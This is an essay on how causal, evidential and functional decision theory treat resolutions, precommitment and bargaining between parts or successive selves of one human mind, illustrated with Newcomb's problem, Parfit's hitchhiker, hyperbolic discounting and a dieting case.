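# Self-prediction and precommitment in agents made of subagents, under functional decision theory

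## Predictors, decision theories and divided selves

A resolution is an intention that someone forms in order to withstand a contrary desire later on. A woman might resolve on Sunday to exercise on Wednesday evening, knowing that by then she will be tired and want to stay at home. She has kept some resolutions like this and broken others. She has reason to ask whether she will keep this one, because she may pay for a class or turn down an invitation if she believes she will. Her belief may also affect whether she keeps it, since people who expect to fail often stop trying. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have long studied her situation as a problem of self-control. Some writers on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, also treat it as a problem in which an agent chooses after somebody else has predicted the choice. On their view, the parts of a mind, or a person's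 earlier and later selves, can act as predictors of one another.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard puzzle about prediction, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent may take two boxes, A and B, or box B alone. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor, who has already studied her and left, put the million in box B only if he predicted that she would leave box A behind. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets his accuracy at 99 per cent.

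| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Philosophers have never agreed on the answer. In a 2020 survey, 39 per cent chose both boxes and 31 per cent chose only box B.

The rival theories share a general rule: weigh the value of each outcome by the probability that it would come about if one did the act, add up, and pick the act with the highest total. They part ways over what "if one did the act" means. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best expected effects:

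CDT: choose the act *a* that maximises E[V | do(act = *a*)]

Here V is the value of the outcome and E is its expected value. The operator "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets the act to *a*, changes whatever the act causes, and leaves everything else the same. Taking a box does not affect a past prediction, so the probability *p* that box B is full is the same for either choice. Taking only box B is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more for any *p*, so a follower of CDT takes both. A good predictor usually foresees this and leaves box B empty, so she usually gets $1,000.

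Evidential decision theory (EDT) replaces effects with news. Its follower chooses the act that she would be happiest to learn she had performed:

EDT: choose the act *a* that maximises E[V | act = *a*]

This is ordinary conditional probability, with the act treated as evidence. Taking only box B is strong evidence that it is full, so that choice has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both boxes has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, so she takes only box B.

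Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the same verdict on other grounds. Its follower chooses the output of her decision procedure that is best given everything that depends on that output, predictions included:

FDT: choose the output *a* that maximises E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = *a*)]

P stands for her beliefs, G for her map of what depends on what, and x for what she has observed. She again uses the "do" operator, but now applies it to the result of her reasoning instead of the movement of her hand. The predictor modeled that reasoning, so his prediction changes with its result, and the expected payoffs are again $990,000 and $11,000.

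EDT and FDT give different answers to the smoking lesion problem. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. A follower of EDT gives up smoking because lighting a cigarette would be evidence that she has the lesion. Followers of CDT and FDT smoke because abstaining cannot remove the lesion. Followers of some refined versions of EDT also smoke, but they take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, proposed a test that distinguishes Newcomb's problem from a variant of the lesion problem with chewing gum and a gene. The test is whether a follower of CDT would bind herself beforehand. She would bind herself to taking one box before the predictor examines her, because that causes him to fill it, but she has no reason to bind herself to avoiding gum.

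The woman with the resolution could be in either position. If she stays at home on Wednesday, she learns something bad about her character, as the smoker learns something bad about her arteries. Whether she also loses something by staying at home depends on whether anything was tracking her choice.

### What it is for a prediction to depend on a choice

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the agent's reasoning and the prediction subjunctive dependence. In their example, two calculators on opposite sides of the globe run the same program to add 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who reads 7336 on one display knows what the other shows, and if the program gave a different result, both displays would show it. By contrast, if both calculators merely happen to be pink, the second would still be pink had the first been green. Their definition also covers ordinary causation,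 such as when someone copies down what a calculator shows, but functional decision theory differs from CDT only where neither thing causes the other.

Pearl explained how to infer causes from observation and experiment, but nobody has a general method for discovering subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they don't have one, so their formula needs the map G as an input. This matters little for a predictor in a thought experiment, where the map is stipulated, but drawing the map is most of the work of applying the formula to the parts of a mind.

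The idea behind functional decision theory predates its name. In 2010 Yudkowsky added a node representing the agent's abstract computation to the usual causal diagram, and linked it to every place where that computation runs, such as the agent's head and the predictor's model. An agent following timeless decision theory (TDT) chooses as if determining the output of every instance of the computation at once. Yudkowsky described this procedure in words and left the formal algorithm for later. The 2017 paper gave a formula that differs from CDT's only in what the agent intervenes on and how she uses her observations.

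For minds, it matters that the predictor need not run an exact copy of the agent. Yudkowsky's 2010 agent still takes one box if the predictor uses some other computation whose output agrees, or only probably agrees, with the agent's. How probable the agreement must be depends on the payoffs. If the predictor is right with probability *q* whichever way the agent chooses, one box is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and two are worth (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so one box is better when *q* is above 0.5005. This threshold is low only because $1,000,000 is so much larger than $1,000. If being trusted is worth 10 units to someone and breaking the trust is worth another 6, the predictor must be right more than 80 per cent of the time for keeping the trust to be the better choice.

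The condition "whichever way the agent chooses" is easy to overlook, because a predictor can usually be right without meeting it. A friend who predicts that every resolution will fail will be right about most procrastinators, but her forecast does not vary with what they do, so going to the gym would not earn anyone her trust.

An updateless agent acts on the policy that was best before she learned which situation she is in. Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem is an example. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts a million in box B only if he predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the thousand in the other box. If she sees two full boxes and follows CDT or EDT, she takes both, since she can see that the million is there. If she follows FDT, she leaves the thousand, because she asks which response to seeing full boxes does best, and people disposed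 to take both seldom see them full. Parfit's hitchhiker, whom a driver rescues only if she foresees that he will pay her afterwards, has the same structure. In the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent chooses a policy that specifies a response to everything she might observe. They name Wei Dai's 2009 work among the forerunners of their theory.

Soares defends ignoring what one can see, perverse as it sounds, in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange with an anonymous correspondent. A predictor has to picture a scene to foresee how an agent would respond to it, and the agent's response helps determine whether the scene can ever occur. The agent should therefore not assume that the scene is real while she is still deciding.

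On Wednesday the woman learns that it is raining and that her legs ache. An updateless chooser would respond to the rain and aching legs with whatever policy was best as judged from Sunday, which is close to what people mean by keeping a resolution. One large difference is that the agent in Newcomb's problem wants the same things before and after the prediction, whereas someone facing a temptation may not. It is then unclear whether to rank the policies by what she wanted earlier or by what she wants now.

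### Two senses of "subagent"

Writers on divided minds use "subagent" for two different things. Some mean parts of the mind that are active at the same time. Sotala, who has written a long series of essays on such models, has in mind the everyday remark that one part of a person wants something and another part does not. His *Sequence introduction* treats the picture of a human as a single agent with beliefs and goals as a useful simplification that breaks down in places, such as akrasia, or acting against one's better judgement. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019) explains akrasia as disagreement between parts, using a mechanism from neuroscience. Several brain systems send competing "bids" for an action to the basal ganglia, a region that helps to select movements, and a strong bid suppresses the others until one action wins. When someone is trying to stop looking at a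 phone when bored, a habit bids for the phone and a planning system bids against it. Sotala uses the term "protectors" for parts that formed to prevent a past harm from happening again, and their bids carry more weight than the rest.

Sotala also quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's observation that people promise themselves rewards for working and then do not always follow through. If some part of the mind keeps track of these broken promises, the person's later promises lose credibility. But Sotala allows a more modest reading, in which the parts are only different sets of beliefs that a single system consults in turn. A set of beliefs that forecasts nothing cannot play the predictor in Newcomb's problem, so whether the comparison with that problem applies depends on which reading is right in a given case.

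Other writers mean time-slices, treating the agent at each moment as a separate chooser. The classic source is the economist Robert Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), which describes a consumer who plans his spending over a period and reconsiders the plan as time passes. Strotz called today's planner "a different person with a new discount function" and the individual over time "an infinity of individuals". Ainslie's *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction* (2013) describes successive selves who bargain across time. *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1978) combines the two views, with one lasting planner set over a separate "doer" for each period.

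Dividing a person into successive selves allows different interactions than dividing her into parts that persist over time. Sunday's self can predict what Wednesday's self will do and restrict her options, but the two never exist at the same time, and Wednesday's self cannot reward Sunday's self for trusting her. A part that exists on both days, however, can observe how the person treats it one week and withhold effort the next.

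### Why Wednesday's self wants something else

The woman can change her mind between Sunday and Wednesday even if nothing unexpected happens. Strotz traced such changes to the way people discount the future. The weight someone gives to a future pleasure may depend on its date, as with champagne on a birthday, or on how far away it is. Weighting by distance can lead to changes of mind because the distance shrinks as the days pass. Strotz proved that a person who keeps reconsidering her original plan will depart from it, even if all her expectations about her tastes and means prove correct, unless the weight she gives to future pleasures falls by the same proportion for each further day of delay.

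Ainslie holds that people in fact discount hyperbolically, and that they inherited the tendency from their non-human ancestors:

V = A / (1 + kD)

A is the reward's value if received immediately, D is the delay, and k measures impatience. Suppose that for the woman k is 1 per day, an evening's rest on Wednesday is worth 50, and exercising on Wednesday brings a benefit worth 100 that she feels only on Saturday.

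| Judged on | Resting | Exercising |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 50/4 = 12.5 | 100/7 = 14.3 |
| Monday | 50/3 = 16.7 | 100/6 = 16.7 |
| Tuesday | 50/2 = 25 | 100/5 = 20 |
| Wednesday | 50/1 = 50 | 100/4 = 25 |

On Sunday she sincerely prefers exercise to rest. By Monday she is indifferent, and on Wednesday she values rest twice as much as exercise, which is a preference reversal. If she had discounted at a constant 10 per cent a day, she would have valued exercise about 1.46 times as much as rest on each of those days.

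The evidence for the exact shape of the discount curve is mixed. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* (2014), a systematic review, reports that hyperbolas consistently fit choices between delayed rewards very well. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* (2021) points out that a constant-rate curve can also produce reversals if the smaller reward has a steeper rate than the larger one, though this requires a second parameter. Newall and Peacey (2026), in *It will be worth it, in the end*, are more sceptical. They cite experiments in which choices shift from trial to trial or with the wording of the rewards, and some in which the usual bias towards the present is reversed. In their own model, people discount sensibly but only as far ahead as they manage to imagine, so picturing the future further ahead helps them resist temptation. In one study they mention,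 heroin addicts asked to continue a story about a man thinking of his future looked nine days ahead on average, while matched controls looked 4.7 years ahead. The model is theoretical and still needs direct tests. It still allows for preference reversals, which are all that most arguments about resolutions require.

### Precommitment, resolution and self-prediction

According to Strotz, a person who knows this about herself can either precommit or plan consistently. Precommitting means taking a step now that removes or penalises a later option. The woman might hire a trainer who charges for missed sessions. Strotz himself had his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He thought people would precommit far more often if they were sure of their future tastes and opportunities. Planning consistently means picking the best plan among those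 she will actually follow, which requires an accurate forecast of her own conduct but no commitment device.

A resolution differs from both of these because it leaves all her options open and their payoffs unchanged. The philosopher Edward McClennen contrasted the "sophisticated" chooser, who binds himself in advance as Ulysses did with ropes and a mast, with the "resolute" one, who simply carries out the plan. Yudkowsky works through McClennen's example of a game in which a player earns 3 if the other player can rely on him and 2 if not. A device that guarantees his good conduct might cost 0.2, leaving him 2.8. Being resolute would save him the 0.2, but only if the other player knows he is resolute, and a purely mental resolution may not convince that player. Ulysses has no one else to convince because his problem is wholly internal, and Yudkowsky says a mental resolution is enough for such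 problems. A mind whose parts form expectations about one another falls between these cases, because its problem is internal but its parts still have to convince one another.

Finally, self-prediction is a forecast of one's own future choice. The woman may resolve to exercise and expect to fail. She may expect to exercise without having resolved to, because she always does. She may hire the trainer because she expects to fail. Ainslie closely links the forecast to the resolution. He argues that each choice is a test case for what a person can expect of her later selves, so skipping one session also makes her next resolution less credible. He cites experiments in which subjects chose the larger, later reward more often after someone pointed out that their present choice might predict their future ones. Binding them to their first choice for the whole series had a stronger effect. Ainslie calls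 these results only suggestive, because a forecast that influences the choice it predicts is hard to isolate in an experiment.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that agents who follow FDT don't need binding precommitments, because they already act as they would have bound themselves to act. This does not automatically carry over to people, so the trainer's fee may still be worth paying. The V in the formula is the value of the outcome to the agent who is choosing. Wednesday's self can follow FDT, compare 50 with 25, and still stay on the sofa, unless something else she cares about on Wednesday depends on how she chooses.

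Three questions help to establish whether anything depends on the agent's choice in a particular case. The first is whether the predictor is another person, a part of the mind active at the same time, or an earlier self. The second is how the forecast and the choice are related. The forecast may depend on the choice, as in Newcomb's problem; the choice may depend on the forecast, as when someone stays at home because she expects to; or both may depend on a third factor, like the lesion in the smoking lesion problem. The third is how reliable the forecast is, both for the resolutions people keep and for the ones they break.

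## Bargaining with a part of oneself that predicts

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a hitchhiker who needs somebody to believe his promise. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, he is dying in the desert when a driver stops and offers to take him to the city if he agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She cannot make him pay once they arrive, but she can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Dying would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000, so the ride is worth far more to him than $1,000. But he would pay only after the ride, when he no longer needs her.

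A part of a mind can be in the same position. The part that wants to work may need another part to cooperate today, in exchange for something the first part can deliver only at the weekend. Whether functional decision theory helps them make this deal depends on what the other part can predict and how it predicts it.

### The hitchhiker at the cash machine

A hitchhiker who follows CDT would keep his money once he reached the city, because the driver cannot take the ride back and paying her would cost him $1,000 and gain him nothing. He can predict this in the desert, so he cannot honestly say that he will pay, and 99 times in 100 the driver sees that he is lying and leaves him there. A hitchhiker who follows EDT does no better, because in the city he already knows that he is safe and would learn from paying only that he is $1,000 poorer.

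Both men would gladly bind themselves if they could. Yudkowsky imagines people who live among chocolate-chip cookies and have evolved the ability to make resolutions they cannot reconsider. A hitchhiker with that ability could follow CDT and still survive, because making the resolution in the desert would cause the driver to believe him.

A follower of FDT needs no such ability. At the cash machine he asks what his decision procedure should output when it finds itself in the city. The driver's judgement in the desert was a judgement about that very output, so when he imagines the output changing, he imagines her judgement changing with it:

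Paying: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

Refusing: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

He pays, and because he could foresee this too, his promise in the desert was sincere. The sum still includes dying in the desert, although he can see the city around him. A follower of CDT or EDT uses what he sees to rule out possibilities, but a follower of FDT uses it to identify which output he is choosing, here the response to having reached the city, and then counts everything that depends on that output.

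Paying is still better when the driver is much less perceptive than this. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) reworks the case with a driver who is right only 70 per cent of the time. Paying then has an expected value of −$300,700, against −$700,000 for not paying. Topper calls this advantage "costless commitment", meaning that the hitchhiker does as well as if he had bound himself to pay, without spending anything to do so.

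Some philosophers have resisted this reasoning. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal that rejected it, explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) why he thinks their account is wrong. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill defends a principle that the hitchhiker violates by paying. He calls it Guaranteed Payoffs, and it requires someone who is certain of her situation and of each act's payoff to choose the act with the highest payoff.

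MacAskill's own example is harsher. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, has left two open boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. Taking the left-hand box is free, but the predictor put a bomb in it if she foresaw that the agent would take the right-hand one. The agent can see that the bomb is there. An agent following FDT still takes the left-hand box, because people disposed to take it almost never find a bomb in it, and burns to death. Defenders of FDT can reply that this will almost never happen, while people with the opposite disposition lose $100 practically every time. That is true, but it doesn't help the person looking at the bomb. Anyone who sides with MacAskill here should also resist the argument that a planner ought to keep its word to another part of the same mind. The planner stands to lose far less, but when the time comes to keep its word,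 it too will know its circumstances, and it will already have what it wanted.

Some people's sympathy for paying the driver may have little to do with decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that many who would pay her would also take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which has the same structure. One explanation they offer is that cheating the driver means betraying someone who saved your life. A hitchhiker who would find the guilt worse than losing $1,000 will pay no matter which decision theory he follows. We therefore have to leave guilt out of the payoffs to see what FDT itself contributes inside a mind.

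### A working evening for a free Sunday

The two parties to a bargain can also be parts of one person. A woman has a planning part that wants to spend Thursday evening working, and the evening is worth 10 to it. She also has a restless part that can spoil the evening by making her reach for her phone. The restless part lets the work go ahead only if it expects the planner to leave Sunday free. The planner would rather do chores on Sunday, so leaving the day free lowers its payoff by 3. For now, only this weekend matters.

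| | Restless part expects a free Sunday | Restless part expects chores |
|---|---|---|
| Planner would keep faith | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0 |
| Planner would break faith | 10 | 0 |

Let *q* be the probability that the restless part forecasts correctly, whichever way the planner would choose. A planner that keeps faith can expect 7*q*, and one that breaks faith can expect 10(1 − *q*). Keeping faith is better when

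7*q* > 10(1 − *q*), that is, when *q* > 10/17, or about 0.59.

If the restless part predicts correctly nine times in ten, a faithful planner gets 6.3 on average and a faithless one gets 1. A planner that follows CDT is faithless. By Sunday the work is already done, and taking the day off would lower the planner's payoff by 3 and gain it nothing, so it starts on the chores.

If the evening is worth V and the Sunday costs C, the same steps give the general condition:

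*q* > V / (2V − C)

The threshold is close to one half when the planner loses almost nothing by keeping its promise, and it approaches 1 as that loss approaches the value of the evening. With V at 10, a loss of 5 requires an accuracy of 0.67 and a loss of 8 requires 0.83. For the hitchhiker, who pays $1,000 for $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.50025. These thresholds are lower than they would be in a bargain structured like Newcomb's problem, because a planner that never got its evening owes no Sunday and so has nothing to gain from breaking its promise. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can take the extra money even if the predictor distrusted her. With stakes of 10 and 3, that kind of bargain would require an accuracy of 0.65.

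A single *q* also leaves out the possibility that the restless part is better at recognising a faithful planner than at catching a faithless one. If it permits the evening with probability *a* when the planner would keep faith and *b* when it would not, keeping faith is better only if *b*/*a* is below (V − C)/V, which here is 0.7. A trusting restless part that permits 95 per cent of the faithful planner's evenings and 70 per cent of the faithless one's makes betrayal slightly better, with an expected value of 7 against 6.65. A suspicious one that permits 50 per cent and 10 per cent makes keeping faith much better, at 3.5 against 1, although it refuses half of the evenings it could safely have allowed.

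The story works only if the restless part can stop her from working on Thursday but not on Sunday. If it could stop her on any day, it would take Sunday off without needing a promise. It might lose this power for ordinary reasons. For instance, a Monday deadline may have frightened her enough by Sunday morning to override the restlessness.

The planner's debt to the restless part is in one respect firmer than a debt to an earlier self. Thoma (2016), in *Negotiating with Myself*, asks why anyone should keep an agreement with a self who has since changed her mind. She compares it to owing a favour to a neighbour who has come to despise you and no longer wants your company. Neither self-interest nor fairness seems to require you to force your help on her. But the restless part is still there on Sunday and still wants the day off, so the planner's debt does not lapse for that reason.

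### What the restless part would have to know

The restless part can predict the planner well and still give it no reason to keep the bargain. If the restless part predicts from the record, and the planner has granted nine of the last ten Sundays, it will expect the planner to grant the next one. This forecast will usually be right if the planner is consistent. But the record is complete by Thursday, so the restless part will permit the evening with the same probability *p* whatever the planner would do this Sunday. Keeping the bargain then yields 7*p* and breaking it yields 10*p*, so breaking it is better for every *p* above zero.

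In his objection to FDT, MacAskill notes that a predictor could go by past conduct, or by nationality if Scots tended to take one box and the English two, without running anything like the agent's own reasoning. He argues that a follower of FDT would treat such a forecast as mere correlation and take both boxes. Since most realistic predictors work this way, he thinks FDT fails to give its supporters the answer they want in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which inspired the theory.

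Access to the planner's intentions would help the restless part more than the record does. Topper argues that people are partly transparent to one another, which is why poker players study their opponents as well as their cards. A part of the same mind may be better placed than a stranger to read the planner. It might notice on Thursday that the planner is already counting on Sunday for the chores. But the planner can also sincerely intend on Thursday to give up Sunday, and then reason differently when the day comes. The restless part therefore needs to understand the reasoning that the planner will use on Sunday. Shared memory could supply some of this understanding. If the restless part remembers how the planner argued itself out of earlier promises, it can run through the argument again with this week's facts.

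### Copies, modellers and learners

Parts can therefore cooperate on quite different terms, depending on how one is related to another.

A copy runs the same decision procedure as the planner. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) concludes that an agent who controls her own algorithm also controls her twin's. The match may be imperfect. In a prisoner's dilemma that Topper uses, two players earn 7 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 10 and the other player earns 1. If their choices match 80 per cent of the time, the expected payoff is 5.8 for cooperating (0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1) and 5.2 for defecting (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10). Cooperating has the higher expected payoff at any match rate above 75 per cent.

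The planner and the restless part want different things, so they are not full copies of each other. They might still share the small piece of reasoning that determines whether they honour a deal. That could be enough for a symmetrical bargain, in which each gives something up without knowing what the other has done. Successive selves who face the same temptation every day are more likely to be copies of each other.

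A modeller has its own aims and represents the planner's reasoning to forecast it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the agent in Newcomb's problem as having a "twin" inside the predictor's mind, although the predictor herself may decide quite differently. Parfit's driver is a modeller, and the threshold of 10/17 applies only if the restless part is one too.

A learner only adjusts to how the planner has treated it. Anna Salamon describes a part like this in *Ayn Rand’s model of “living money”; and an upside of burnout* (2024), which she labels a toy model. In it, a person's conscious, verbal planner earns willpower from the rest of the psyche by choosing things that nourish it. The planner spends willpower when it drags the person to disappointing first dates, and gets back more than it spent if the dates lead to a good long-term romance. In Salamon's account, burnout happens when too many of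 the planner's bets fail and it runs out of credibility, so it can no longer get the rest of the psyche to follow its suggestions.

When the predictor is a learner, this Sunday's choice causally affects next week's evening. Planners that follow FDT and CDT both take this effect into account. The two theories disagree about non-causal dependence, which arises only with copies and modellers. Suppose a single breach ends all cooperation, and the planner values each week at a fraction *d* of the week before. By giving up Sunday, the planner loses 3 now and preserves future evenings worth 7*d*/(1 − *d*) in total. That total exceeds 3 whenever *d* is above 0.3, so even a fairly short-sighted follower of CDT keeps its word. Economists can describe such bargains without a new decision theory. *Promises, Promises…* (Carrillo and Dewatripont, 2001) models a person with inconsistent preferences over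 time who can make promises, and who loses money or reputation if she breaks them.

The planner's choice on the last Sunday can depend on whether the restless part is a learner or a modeller. If the woman's project ends this week and the planner will never need another evening, the planner has no reputation left to protect. It will then take the day for chores if the restless part is a learner, whether it follows CDT or FDT. But a planner that follows FDT still gives up the day to a modeller, because the restless part foresaw on Thursday what the planner would do. Topper contrasts classical game theory, where an action affects only one's future reputation, with the case of a partly transparent agent, whose plans affect how far others trust it in the present round.

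The same difference suggests a test for which kind of part one has. If the planner quietly decides on Thursday to use Sunday for chores, a modeller should become harder to work with that same evening, whereas a learner would not react until it had lost its Sunday. A learner can also get stuck in distrust, because once it stops letting the planner have evenings, the planner has no chance to prove itself trustworthy. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* describes how such distrust can persist even between instances of one agent that share a reward.

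MacAskill doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between a predictor and a mere regularity. He imagines a physical condition, like the smoker's lesion, that both inclines people to take one box and causes the money to be there. A follower of FDT takes both boxes in this case. MacAskill then adds someone who inspects the condition and fills the box accordingly, and supposes that the follower should now take one box. Many cases lie in between, such as an inspector who barely understands what he is doing, and MacAskill finds it implausible that the right choice should flip somewhere among them. This is a practical worry for a restless part, since any forecasting it does may be very crude.

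The flip in the best choice is less troubling than it looks, because the two options are worth almost the same at the point where it happens. The planner can calculate what each is worth even if it is unsure which kind of part it is dealing with. Suppose the restless part has probability *r* of being a modeller with an accuracy of 0.9, and otherwise goes by the record and permits the evening nine times in ten regardless. Keeping the bargain is worth 6.3 either way. Breaking it is worth 9 − 8*r*, which falls smoothly as *r* rises and drops below 6.3 once *r* passes about 0.34.

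This reply does not answer MacAskill's deeper complaint. He describes a foreign calculator that displays positive answers with a minus sign and negative answers without one. Whether it runs the same algorithm as an ordinary calculator depends on what the minus sign means to its users, and he thinks no other fact settles it. If he is right, there may also be no fact about whether some activity in the woman's brain counts as a model of her planner's reasoning, in which case *r* is not the probability of anything definite.

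### How two agents could become one

An online exchange about self-prediction produced a simpler objection. One participant held that akrasia is a failure to predict oneself. On this view, a correct decision procedure picks the best act by definition, so someone who predicts that she will follow it does what is best. Another replied that a human being is more like two agents, one ambitious and talkative, the other inclined to stay in bed and partly in control of what the person does. Perfectly predicting their combined behavior would not prevent it. A third participant then asked how a correct decision theory turns two agents into one.

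The FDT formula contains one decision procedure, one set of beliefs and one measure of value, all belonging to the part that runs it. When the planner settles its output, it settles what it will do on Sunday and whatever depends on that. This does not make the restless part care about the work or change how it reasons. If the restless part ruins four evenings in five whatever the planner is going to do, a planner that follows FDT behaves just like one that follows CDT. Topper's FDT agent likewise stops cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma when the other player neither shares its procedure nor predicts it. The planner may even correctly forecast that no work will get done tonight.

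The bargain, however, does not require a single agent. Parfit's driver need not follow FDT or care whether the hitchhiker lives. She wants $1,000 and can tell who will pay. The restless part can also be selfish and use a conventional decision theory. If it loses 2 units of utility from a working evening and gains 5 from a free Sunday, it expects to gain by permitting the evening whenever it thinks its chance of getting the Sunday is above 2/5. It moves first, and the planner owes it the Sunday because it gave permission, so CDT is enough. It only has to predict the planner, which it can do without reasoning as the planner does.

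*Akrasia as a collective action problem*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, describes Maud, who sets her alarm for six and then keeps hitting the snooze button. It suggests, among other things, that she negotiate with her morning self, perhaps by allowing herself to sleep in once a week. One reader doubted that the brain contains anything enough like a person to negotiate with, and another thought that any conscious subagents would have to be very stupid. These doubts are a serious objection if the subagent has to model the rest of the person, but a much weaker one if it only has to learn from experience. The second reader noted that conditioning might work on a subagent that could learn at all, for example if Maud let herself sleep late tomorrow only when she had got up on time today.

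The order of the exchange also matters. Suppose the restless part gets its free Sunday first and owes the planner a working evening on Monday. The restless part is now in the hitchhiker's position, because once it has had its Sunday it gains nothing by working on Monday, and the planner's use of FDT does not change that. A planner that foresees this will refuse the Sunday, and both parts will lose a deal that would have suited them. So if only the planner reasons as FDT recommends, it should arrange to get the working evening before it grants the free Sunday. If it has to grant the Sunday first, it can make the next one depend on Monday's work, which gives even a part that only learns from experience a reason to cooperate.

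## Refusing the same snack every day

If a man passes the same pizza shop every afternoon, his selves on different days may be near-copies of each other. In 2011 Zvi Mowshowitz, a member of LessWrong's New York group, described on the forum how he had lost 100 pounds by treating his selves this way. He had developed the method before he knew any decision theory, and he recognised what he had been doing only years later, when he read Yudkowsky's one-sentence summary of timeless decision theory.

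### The garlic knots

Mowshowitz used to stop on his way home from class to buy garlic knots. One day it occurred to him that he would not be so fat if he didn't buy them every day. He asked himself whether he would give up the knots if doing so immediately gave him the full effect of never having eaten them. He didn't know how large the effect would be, but the answer was clearly yes. He walked past the shop and never bought a snack there again.

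A dieter usually compares a pleasure now with a benefit months away, which hyperbolic discounting makes seem smaller. Mowshowitz instead weighed the pleasure against an immediate benefit. He justified this by assuming he would choose the same way next time, so that he was really "deciding what action I would always take in this situation".

He extended the method to the rest of his diet. For each meal he decided how much was worth eating and forbade himself any more. He cut three meals a day to two and gave up all snacks except water. He also weighed himself daily, loosening the rules a little when his weight fell below its previous baseline and tightening them when it rose too far above. Exercise had no measurable effect on his weight, so he put it off. His earlier attempts at precommitment had repeatedly failed, and he was glad that he no longer had to bind himself before each temptation.

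Mowshowitz warned that diets like his almost never work. He thought he had five unusual advantages: very strong willpower in such matters, a liking for setting and keeping rules, complete belief in what he was doing, a life that let him tolerate hunger for a while, and a habit of regarding every change as permanent. His reasoning required one day's choice to be a guide to the next, and his liking for rules and sense of permanence may have made it a better one.

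His report shows that someone can reason this way and stick to the result long enough to lose a great deal of weight. It doesn't show that the reasoning was responsible, because he changed several things at once and there was nobody to compare him with. He also described his thinking in terms from a theory he learned afterwards, which may have changed how he remembered it. People who tried the same reasoning and kept eating have less reason to write about it. Even so, one reader replied that similar ideas had not cured his own akrasia, and another had made much the same comparison but concluded that a thin life without cheesecake was not worth having. A third had used the method to start flossing every night.

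### Two days as a prisoner's dilemma

People who hear of TDT applied to daily life often ask where they would find another agent who reasons that way. Mowshowitz answered that one's own self at another time counts as one. A reader of his post made the comparison more precise for people who discount hyperbolically. Such a person's selves on two different days would each rather both abstain than both eat, but each would most like to eat while the other abstains.

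Some evidence suggests that people treat their later selves rather like other people. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in his review of the essay collection *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*, describes experiments by the psychologist Howard Rachlin. Subjects discounted goods for their future selves by delay and goods for other people by social distance, and both discounts followed the same function. This makes the two-agent model less artificial than it sounds, although two curves of the same shape can have different causes.

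Suppose the payoffs to today's slice are as follows, and the other day's slice faces the same table.

| | The other slice abstains | The other slice eats |
|---|---|---|
| Today's slice abstains | 0 | −4 |
| Today's slice eats | +1 | −3 |

Eating is better by 1 in either column, so it dominates abstaining. But if both slices eat, each gets −3, when each would have had 0 had both abstained, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

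Now let *r* be the probability that the other slice chooses as this one does, whichever way this one chooses.

Abstaining: *r* × 0 + (1 − *r*) × (−4) = 4*r* − 4

Eating: *r* × (−3) + (1 − *r*) × 1 = 1 − 4*r*

Abstaining is better when 8*r* > 5, that is, when *r* > 0.625.

It is easy to overestimate *r* by looking at how often choices on different days match. A man who buys the knots nine days in ten, at random, makes the same choice on any two days 82 per cent of the time, but refusing today would leave his chance of refusing tomorrow at one in ten. For refusing to be worthwhile, the other slice's chance of abstaining must be more than 25 percentage points higher if he abstains than if he eats, because the snack is worth 1 to him and the other slice's restraint is worth 4.

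### What the likeness is worth under each theory

A follower of CDT eats even when *r* is 1, unless his choice affects the other slice's. He may believe that refusing today makes refusing tomorrow easier. For this reason, a later writer on LessWrong proposed a weaker rule than Mowshowitz's. In his example, the first trip to the gym takes 100 units of willpower and each later trip takes 10 fewer, so the first ten trips take 550 units and later ones take no willpower. He suggests crediting each choice with a tenth of the value of always making it. The fraction is a guess, and one reader put his own nearer a hundredth. A follower of CDT can accept such a rule because it depends only on what a choice causes.

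A follower of EDT does not care why the two slices choose alike. In *Evidential Decision Theory*, Ahmed regards decision-making as no less open to outside influence than digestion, so a choice can be a symptom of things it does not cause. If *r* is above 0.625, the follower of EDT abstains, even if the two slices agree only because they share an inherited sweet tooth.

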